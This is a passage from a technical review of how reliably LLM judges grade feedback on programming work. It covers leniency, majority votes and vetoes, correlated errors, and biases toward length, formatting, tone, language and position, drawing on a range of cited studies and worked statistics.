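| Valid comments passed, as a share of all | 88.8% | 57.6% |
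| Invalid comments passed, as a share of all | 5.6% | 30.0% |
| **Pass rate** | **94.4%** | **87.6%** |
| Judge's accuracy | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy of passing everything | 92.5% | 60.0% |

The second writer's comments are wrong more than five times as often, but its pass rate is only about 7 points lower. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that the gap between two writers' pass rates equals the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is $P_c$ in Thakur and colleagues' model. Here that factor is 0.21, so a true gap of 32.5 points shrinks to 6.8. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about 12 times as many comments.

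For the first writer, the judge is less accurate than a rule that passes every comment. The same is true for this judge whenever more than about 86% of the comments are valid, as they are for all six labelled writers. The judge isn't much use as a filter either. Filtering only reduces the share of invalid comments from 7.5% to 6.0%, and two thirds of the comments the judge rejects are valid.

In one test in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checked whether 105 descriptions written by models such as GPT-6 Astra were faithful. It passed all of them, agreeing with the human labels on 102 but missing all three inaccuracies. Three cases are too few to estimate a TNR, since a judge that catches half of all inaccuracies would miss three in a row one time in eight. A low reported failure rate is just as uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer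 transactions that caught about a fifth of failures and reported none in one batch.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would give it an accuracy of 81.5% on the first writer, because it rejects many valid comments. But its factor is 0.37, so it would preserve 12 points of the gap between the two writers, which makes it the better judge for comparing them despite its lower accuracy.

It may still be no better at recognizing errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its willingness to accept. The measure of ability is

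$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{TNR})$$

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the judge in the example, *d′* is 1.75 − 0.67 = 1.08. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 0.99 + 0.09, also 1.08. By this measure, Gemini was stricter but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. A judge with the same ability and no leaning either way would get about 70% of each kind right. Telling a judge to be stricter can move it along this trade-off, but catching more errors without losing more good comments requires better discrimination.

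### Why judges miss errors

One possible reason for this leniency is that the student's work is too hard for the judge. In other subjects, judges do miss more errors when the work is too hard for them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had models look for science solutions that reach the correct answer by an illegitimate shortcut, and found that judges overlooked shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve themselves. In *Cliff* (2026), models that were good at solving mathematics problems were also good at locating the first mistake in a student's solution, though the judge still accepted about 10% of the wrong solutions.

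For short programs, this explanation has become much weaker. In November, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs for *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* None of the six is among the strongest current models. When they had to give a verdict, an explanation and a fix, they accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections located the planted bug. Rejecting correct code was the larger problem, at 5.9% of programs after the labels were corrected. Showing the models what the programs returned on the assignment's examples changed either error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

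However, reviewing a program differs from reviewing a comment about it. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study started from a program known to be wrong and had to assess whether a particular statement about the mistake was true. Even a judge that has identified the real bug can rate a false statement about it as plausible.

There is good evidence that judges are more lenient toward wrong answers that look plausible. In *DevBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores differed from people's by more than two points on 50 of 450 code completions, and 31 of these scores were too high. In 12 cases it rewarded extra code that looked helpful but nobody had asked for. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge rarely accepted wrong answers if it committed to its own answer first, which suggests that seeing the answer had misled it. Jain and colleagues' prompt asked for the student's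 mistakes first, but the judge could already see the writer's comments and corrected program. A better test would have the judge write down its own diagnosis before seeing either.

A judge can also identify a mistake correctly but penalize it less than people do. In *RealMath-Eval*, judges had a reference solution and a marking rubric, yet Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 28.7% of real students' exam answers. In 26 of these 64 cases, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it penalized gaps in the logic too lightly. Vague marking rules are unlikely to explain these errors, because two human graders never differed by two points or more on a sample of 50 answers. Gemini was at least two points off on only 12.8% of solutions that models had written in the style of students, so testing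 a judge on invented student work can make it look more accurate than it is.

Some of the judges' apparent misses may be errors in the human labels. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and found real defects in 77 of them. Jain and colleagues' data could have the reverse problem, with valid comments labelled invalid. If people had wrongly rejected 1% of the valid comments, those would make up about a tenth of everything labelled invalid. The comments labelled invalid that all 14 judges passed would be the first to recheck.

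### Whether a correct solution helps

A correct solution does help the judge, but a wrong one can be worse than none. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models from late 2025 mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The table shows the average error as a share of the available marks.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
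|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |

The false solutions contained changes such as a flipped sign or a doubled number. The judges often gave correct answers almost no marks because the answers didn't match these solutions. The prompt required strict marking against the solution, so the judges were partly following instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which may make them easier to mark than real students' answers.

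In Jain and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the corrected program and the comments. If that model had misinterpreted the assignment, both could contain the same mistake, and a judge that treated the program as correct would pass the comments. Running the assignment's tests on the program first would catch many such cases, but not a false comment that comes with a correct program.

### Majority votes and vetoes

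Jain and colleagues tried different ways of combining the 14 judges. They used each one to estimate the share of valid comments for the six labelled writers, and compared the methods by their largest error.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after data repair | 4.8 points |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, after data repair | 2.8 points |

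The worst single estimate was too low. A judge passed only 75.2% of all Qwen Coder Plus's comments, although 92.8% of all its comments were valid. Leniency inflates a pass rate less when nearly all the comments deserve to pass.

Initially, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match a comment, for example because the judge had reworded it. Matching reworded comments and nonstandard labels reduced this to 3.5%. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so missing verdicts counted toward rejection. The veto counted only explicit "invalid" votes, so missing verdicts affected it much less.

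The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and it passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimates of how many of a writer's comments are valid look accurate mainly because its mistakes cancel out. For a writer whose comments are 92.5% valid, it wrongly rejects 4.2% of all comments and wrongly passes 5.2%, which gives an estimate of 93.5%. For a writer whose comments are 60% valid, the estimate would be 84.9%. The test couldn't reveal this problem because all six writers were between 86% and 96% valid. Guessing 91% for every writer would have been off by at most 4.5 points, which is better than the repaired majority vote. That guess relies on the human labels, but so did the choice of four votes for the veto.

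Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms do. The education company MagicSchool runs 21 LLM judges on its product, and *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that real failures are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them even at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one output in 1,000 is bad, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure. The company's panels do the opposite of a veto and stop as soon as one judge passes the output. A veto makes more sense when a model can write another comment, because rejecting a good one then does little harm.

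### Why more judges add little

All 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid comments. If each judge had missed 75% of invalid comments independently of the others, all 14 would have missed only 1.8% of them. No veto can catch the comments that every judge missed. Letting any one judge veto a comment would catch most of the other invalid comments, but it could reject up to 42% of the valid ones, because all 14 judges correctly passed only 58% of them.

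Majority voting also amplifies whatever most judges do, so it makes a lenient panel more lenient. If fourteen independent judges each caught 25% of invalid comments, a majority vote would catch only 4%.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) measured how much shared errors limit the benefit of voting by having each model compare the same answers several times. The correlation between a model's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In their formula, the chance of a correct vote differs between items. When the correlation is high, a judge is right nearly every time on some items and wrong nearly every time on others, so asking again changes almost nothing. The table applies the formula to a judge that is right 70% of the time.

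| Correlation of errors | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.68 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The formula's predictions for real juries were typically off by less than 1 point, while predictions that assumed independent votes were off by 8 to 9 points. One of the paper's examples is less convincing. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but it started below 50%, where adding independent votes would have lowered it.

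Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

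At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss with ten open models, which were worth 3.5 independent votes.

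*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries on material closer to feedback, including student essays and chemistry answers. A three-model jury never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points, with the largest gap on essays. The comparison favors the single judge because it was chosen as the best on the same data. In practice, finding the best judge requires human labels.

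### Regression on labelled writers

Jain and colleagues' most accurate method uses the pass-rate formula to estimate the judges' error rates and the writers' quality together. Their 14 judges and 14 writers give 196 pass rates. The program estimates each writer's share of valid comments and each judge's true positive and true negative rates. It chooses the values that best fit the pass rates while staying close to the known values for the labelled writers. The researchers got the best results when they penalized errors in the true negative rates most heavily.

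Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. A high pass rate can come from a good writer or from a lenient judge, and pass rates alone don't show which. With labels for one writer, the method matched the best veto. With labels for five writers, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point figure isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, because 1.2 is the average error over six writers, each held out in turn, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Predicting each writer's share from the average of the other five is a fairer comparison, and would be off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error but requires labelling every comment from five writers. Correcting a single judge's pass rate requires only the inverse of the formula and a smaller set of labels.

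The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every writer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may depend on the writer, the type of mistake and the difficulty of the problem. If a new model writes more convincing false comments, the regression will overrate it. Suppose a judge passes 96% of valid comments from any writer, but catches 25% of invalid comments from the labelled writers and only 10% from the new one. If 80% of the new writer's comments are valid, the judge will pass 94.8% of them all, almost the same share as for a labelled writer whose comments are 94% valid.

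Judges' leanings do vary in this way. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen 2.5 7B 1.14 points below the judges' average on one benchmark, while GPT-5.2 scored it only 0.23 points below. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on that benchmark and one of the harshest on another. Error rates measured on one writer's feedback may not hold for another's, especially if the other writer is the judge itself.

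## Length, style and missed changes of substance

A judge may also give a higher score to a longer or more polished version of the same comment, and it may miss a one-word change that makes the advice false.

### Two conditions for a valid score

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the wording, and should change when an edit changes the substance. Each condition has its own rate:

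$$\text{invariance} = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{only the wording changed})$$

$$\text{response to change} = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{the substance changed})$$

Invariance and response have to be reported separately, because neither rate implies the other. A judge that gives every comment a 4 has an invariance of 1 and a response of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. The average of the two rates is 0.5 for both judges, so it doesn't show that they fail to assess the content in different ways.

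The invented hint shows what such edits could look like for feedback. The last two columns show what should happen to the scores.

| Version of the hint | Accuracy | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes to 'positive'. Now try f([5, 2]): what comes back?" | (original) | (original) |
| "'Positive' is right. What does f([5, 2]) return?" | Same | Same |
| "No to 'positive'. Now try f([5, 2]): what comes back?" | Lower | Lower |
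| "Yes to 'positive'. Now try f([1, 1]): what comes back?" | Same | Lower |

The third version changes one word, which reverses the advice and steers the student away from the correct part of the answer. The fourth contains no false statement, but f([1, 1]) returns 2, which is also the number of positive numbers in the list, so the result would seem to the student to confirm the wrong description. The size of an edit therefore doesn't show whether it matters, and an edit can matter for one criterion but not another.

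G-Eval scores vary even when the text stays the same, so a tester needs a cutoff for what counts as a change. With 20 samples per score and the hint's variance of 0.73, two scores for the same text will differ by more than 0.44 about one time in ten from sampling alone. A tester could set the cutoff so that 90% of reworded comments count as unchanged, then count the reversed comments whose scores drop by more than the cutoff.

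### Changes that judges miss

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* used a similar approach in August 2026, but with scientific claims instead of feedback. The judges assessed whether a sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". After three people checked the edits, 246 of 288 edits of substance and 96 of 190 edits of wording remained in the test.

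Each of the seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each judge at which its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the wording edits. At those cutoffs, the verdicts stayed the same on an average of 94.5% of the wording edits (invariance of 0.945), but the judges missed about two thirds of the changes of substance (average response to change of 0.319).

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
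|---|---|
| Different formatting | 2.9% |
| Different level of formality | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | 8.4% |
| Hedge removed ("may improve" to "improves") | 21.0% |
| Claim extended to a wider population | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Quantifier strengthened ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the most changes of substance (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout to the fewest (9.3%). All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Changing "yes" to "no" in a hint is also a more obvious change than deleting "may". But feedback contains hedges too, and a judge that overlooks them will score "this loop may be the problem" and "this loop is the problem" alike.

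The invariance of 0.945 does not measure the effect of length, because the researchers dropped both kinds of edit that made sentences longer. The annotators had disagreed too often about whether those edits changed the meaning. Some of the padding, such as "as is well known", made a claim of its own.

### Conflicting results on length

When length varies freely, LLM judges often choose the longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V3.1) compare the summaries. The judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

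The researchers then had each model revise its summaries until they were close to a tenth of the article's length. After each attempt, a program counted the words and gave the model the difference from the target. With the revised summaries, the longer one won 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser shrank to about one word.

A longer summary has room for more facts, and cutting it can remove some of them. The fall from 74% to 57% could therefore reflect less bias, less content or both. The study did not collect human ratings, which could help separate these explanations.

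The audit by Norman and colleagues seems to show the opposite. It used MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes, and measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. For all 21 judges, the correlation was below 0.011. The equivalent figure for the summaries was 0.25 before length control and 0.16 after it, so the statistic used doesn't explain the conflict. The models used don't explain it either, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS 120B were judges in both studies.

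The material probably explains part of it, because the summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, and length can decide the verdict when two texts differ in little else. Chatbot answers often differ in more obvious ways. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the audited models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict was a tie. The middle column shows how often the judge chose the longer answer minus how often it chose the shorter one.

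| Judge | Preference for expanded answers (Soumik) | Correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

A model can therefore show almost no length bias on one set of texts and a strong one on another. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond the single prompt and data set they used.

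Their correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge with no length bias at all would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in one direction or the other, just by chance:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2391}} \approx 0.02$$

All 21 values are about half that or less. This could be a coincidence, because the judges saw the same pairs and their chance errors are related. The calculation could also be flawed. Each pair appeared in both orders, and if the program swapped the answers without reversing the length difference, a consistent judge's verdicts would cancel out. Someone would need to recalculate the figures from the raw verdicts before treating them as evidence that length bias has disappeared.

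Other tests add meaningless text and measure how the scores change. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string to answers, and their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. In the only such test on feedback, which was small, Rai and Kovashka added "This was observed during practice" to coaching remarks. GPT-4o's average scores for specificity and for how easily the athlete could act on the remark each rose by 0.05 points.

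### When longer feedback is better

A judge that prefers longer feedback isn't always wrong, because explanations take space. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and found that feedback improved learning by 0.48 standard deviations on average. The effect depended substantially on how much information the feedback contained.

Experiments comparing an explanation with the correct answer alone have had mixed results. In *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, explanations improved test results, but the advantage was largest on an immediate test and smallest after a week. *The Effects of Different Feedback Types on Learning With Mobile Quiz Apps* found no difference between giving the correct answer and adding information about it, either in the laboratory or on students' own phones.

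For generated feedback, the evidence is weaker and less favorable to longer comments. *It's Complicated* analyzed about 4,400 first attempts in a web development course between September 2025 and June 2026. After longer comments, students were less likely to get their next submission right and needed more attempts and more time. The longer comments may not have caused this, since a difficult mistake can require both a longer explanation and more work.

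Quality ratings don't depend only on length either. When Chen and colleagues had people rate feedback on descriptions of code, longer feedback scored slightly higher overall. But the teaching assistant who wrote the longest feedback scored below the language model, while another who wrote fairly short feedback scored near the top. Chen and colleagues suspect that some earlier studies found models better than instructors partly because the instructors' comments were much shorter.

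Judges may value detail more than students do. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 321 Japanese high-school students rated generated feedback on the students' biology answers. The models tended to overrate feedback that was highly detailed or full of symbols. But students' ratings don't show how much they learned, and some may have undervalued detail that would have helped them.

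### Separating length from quality

Length bias is a preference for longer text beyond what its quality warrants, so measuring it requires some control for quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers to one set of medical questions that were twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric and ranked 1.31 places better, on average. The comparison accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. It did not account for how complete or accurate each answer was, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher scores.

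With human ratings of the same comments, a regression can separate the two:

$$\text{judge's score} = a + b \times \text{human score} + c \times \log_2(\text{words})$$

Here *c* is the number of points the judge adds for each doubling of length when the human score stays the same. If people also prefer longer comments because they are more helpful, *b* captures that. When the human scores are noisy, length carries information about quality that they miss, so *c* can be positive even for an unbiased judge. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this problem, but if people are also biased by length, the regression will hide the same bias in the judge.

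Controlled edits can test a judge without a full set of ratings. In addition to the test with expanded answers, Soumik cut 25 answers short so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Together, the two tests distinguish a judge that rewards completeness from one that rewards length.

A padded version of the hint could add "This comment is about your description." A shortened version could stop after "Yes to 'positive'." The guidance score should stay the same for the padded version and fall for the shortened one. People still need to check the edits, because the annotators of scientific claims often disagreed about whether added words changed the meaning.

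### Labels that surface features can predict

High agreement with people doesn't rule out these problems, because people's labels may also depend on length and style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well a simple program could predict the labels in public data sets using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and patterns of characters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

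| Data set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The researchers describe such labels as leaking. A judge could match 67% of MT-Bench's votes without using the content of any answer. The judges in Norman and colleagues' audit matched 79% to 85% of the votes when ties were left out. A judge at 85% is about 35 points above guessing but only about 18 points above the program, and only those 18 points are evidence that it used the content.

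The labels may be correct despite leakage, as voters may have preferred longer answers for being more complete. But such labels can't show whether a judge prefers longer answers for the same reason.

RewardBench tried to remove the advantage of long answers but ended up favouring short ones, so always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, where surface features are least useful for guessing the right answer, presents its answers in three different styles so that style is less of a clue.

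The same check is easy to run on labelled feedback. If word count alone predicts most of a teacher's verdicts, a judge's agreement with the teacher is weak evidence that it can identify good feedback. Adding some short valid comments and long invalid ones, such as the 36-word warm comment, makes the test more informative.

### Tone, authority and formatting

The warm comment is also friendly and confident, and both qualities can sway judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which tests judges for 12 biases. The style tests start with pairs of answers for which human preferences are known. A model removes a feature, such as a confident tone, from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks that the better answer is still better.

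The table shows the percentage of initially correct verdicts that became wrong. Excluding verdicts that were wrong from the start helps separate bias from a judge's inability to tell which answer is better.

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Flattery or agreement | Emotional tone | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 39.7 | 22.3 | 28.2 |
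| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

These biases were much weaker in the 2025 models than in GPT-3.5-turbo, though length and formatting still affected verdicts. The percentages probably overstate the bias, because rewriting an answer can change a verdict for other reasons. Across all 12 tests, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence that the added features biased it toward the worse answer.

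Soumik found a stronger effect of formatting when the content was the same. Four of the five judges clearly preferred answers with markdown headings, bold text and lists over plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Because people showed a weaker preference on the same pairs, better readability is less likely to explain the four judges' choices. If two feedback prompts produce comments with different formatting, converting all comments to plain text before scoring removes this advantage.

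### Language

Judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between right and wrong answers to exam questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

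Most judges favored an English answer over one in another language, at least when the question was also in English. Models tend to favor text they find predictable, but this explained only part of the preference.

Language can also change the strength of other biases. In *BabelJudge* (2026), added length swayed the small model Qwen 2.5 7B more than three times as often in Hindi as in English (0.250 against 0.075). Neither study used feedback, but their results are a good reason to test a judge separately in each language students receive comments in.

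## Position bias in comparisons and in rating scales

A judge's verdict can depend on where a text appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. Unlike length and tone, position is not a feature of the text. To detect this bias in pairwise comparison, a tester runs the judge twice on the same two comments, swapping their order the second time. The table shows the possible outcomes for comments A and B.

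| Outcome | Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | A | A |
| First slot both times | A | B |
| Second slot both times | B | A |
| Tie in one order | A | Tie |
| Tie in both orders | Tie | Tie |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot before and after the comments are swapped, and therefore a different comment. A judge that always picked the first slot would have a flip rate of 100%, and one that chose at random would have a rate of 50%. Swapping doesn't change which comment is better, so at least one of the two verdicts in every flip is wrong, and a tester can establish this without human labels. Researchers call a preference for the first slot primacy and a preference for the last slot recency.

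### An order-swap experiment

In November 2026, Zarei and colleagues ran this test on the news summaries from their study of length, after making them nearly equal in length. The same four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to pick a winner each time. The article came before the two summaries in one prompt layout and after them in the other. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS 120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

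The table shows how often each judge picked the same slot in both orders, as a percentage of all pairs. Bold marks the slot next to the article.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | **52** | 1 | 7 | **26** |
| GPT-4o-mini | **11** | 17 | 10 | **36** |
| GPT-5-mini | **15** | 12 | 8 | **40** |
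| GPT-OSS 120B | **19** | 6 | 11 | **12** |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favored the slot next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's preference reversed when the article moved to the end. If the pattern carries over to feedback, which comment has the advantage could depend on whether the student's work comes before or after the comments.

Some flips are noise. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts on 50 of the articles, with the summaries first, GPT-OSS 120B changed 14.9% of its verdicts, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4o-mini 1.6%. A judge without position bias would flip about as often as it changes its verdicts on identical prompts. More than half of GPT-OSS 120B's flips in that layout could therefore be random, which fits their even split between the two slots. Noise explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips, which occurred on 46% of pairs.

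### Whether position only decides close calls

Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judge falls back on position when the prompt requires a winner but neither summary is clearly better. If so, the most similar pairs should flip most often, meaning that the winner changes when the order is swapped. But flipped pairs were barely more similar than the rest. Their average embedding similarity was 0.876, compared with 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner. The similarity of the summaries' meaning structures was 0.375 for flipped pairs and 0.371 for consistent ones.

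The researchers conclude that the fallback operates across the whole set, because nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart. This is possible, but if nearly all the pairs were hard to tell apart, the similarity test had little chance of refuting their explanation. The results for individual judges support the explanation slightly more. In the three settings with the highest flip rates, flipped pairs were about 0.02 more similar than pairs that did not flip, while in the other five the difference was at most 0.007 in either direction. Similarity is also a poor measure of the gap in quality, because a one-word edit can make a comment false.

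Pairs with a known difference in quality provide a better test. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared a machine learning paper with a version that contained a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did this, its explanation in the order it got right identified the flaw 75.7% of the time, according to another model. Position can therefore change the verdict even when the judge is able to find the flaw, not only in close calls.

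### Differences between judges

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate a separate position effect for each judge. In their model, each pair has a preference θ for text A, and each judge has a pull β toward the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

$$\text{A first: } 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \text{B first: } 2\theta - 2\beta$$

When a judge compares A and B in both orders, adding A's two margins over B cancels the position effect and leaves the preference, while subtracting one margin from the other leaves the position effect. With only one order, a strong preference for A can't be distinguished from a strong bias toward the position A is in.

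In October 2026, they applied the model to 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, with ties allowed. The last column gives the chance, calculated from β, that the judge picks the second of two equally good texts when it doesn't declare a tie.

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | β | Picks second of two equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | 76% |
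| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | 55% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot both times on 79% of pairs, which makes its single verdicts in this set-up almost worthless.

The direction of the bias can vary even within one model. GPT-4o-mini favored the second slot here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Small changes to the prompt can also reverse the bias. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the summaries-first prompt, GPT-4o-mini used it for only 0.5% of verdicts, yet its share of first-slot verdicts rose from 37% to 60%. A tester therefore has to measure position bias with the same prompt and kind of text that the judge will be given in use.

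Stronger judges tend to flip less, meaning they change their verdict less often when the two answers swap places. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead them. The flip rate was 0.320 for the small Qwen3 1.7B and 0.117 to 0.147 for the stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.957. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a pair is wrong in one of the two orders. The eight judges also came from only two model families. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar gap, with verdicts changing on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

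A low average bias can hide many flips. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, each slot's share of wins was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 points away for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without ties, this gap is half the difference between the two kinds of flip:

$$\frac{|\text{first slot twice} - \text{second slot twice}|}{2}$$

Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so GPT-OSS 120B would have a gap of only 0.5 points with the summaries first, even though it flipped on 24% of pairs.

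### Rating scales also have positions

A pointwise judge such as G-Eval scores one comment at a time, so there is no second comment to swap it with. But a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5 works like a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favor the first or last option.

Position bias is hard to see when the scores are listed in the usual order, because the last option is always a 5 and some texts deserve a 5. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) use balanced permutation to separate a judge's preference for a position from its preference for a score. They score each text with ten versions of the rubric, five that rotate the normal order (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on) and five that rotate the reverse order. Every score appears twice in every position, so a judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time,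 however often it gives a particular score.

The table shows how often six open models picked the first and last options when rating SummEval's summaries.

| Judge | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

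GPT-OSS 20B favored the first option, and Gemma 3 27B favored the last. Larger models weren't reliably less biased, since the larger Gemma model was much more biased than the smaller one.

G-Eval's weighted average doesn't remove this bias, because position changes the probabilities that go into it. Take the invented hint, whose score was 3.43, and suppose the judge gives double weight to whichever rating comes last. If the rubric runs from 1 to 5, the extra weight goes to the 5:

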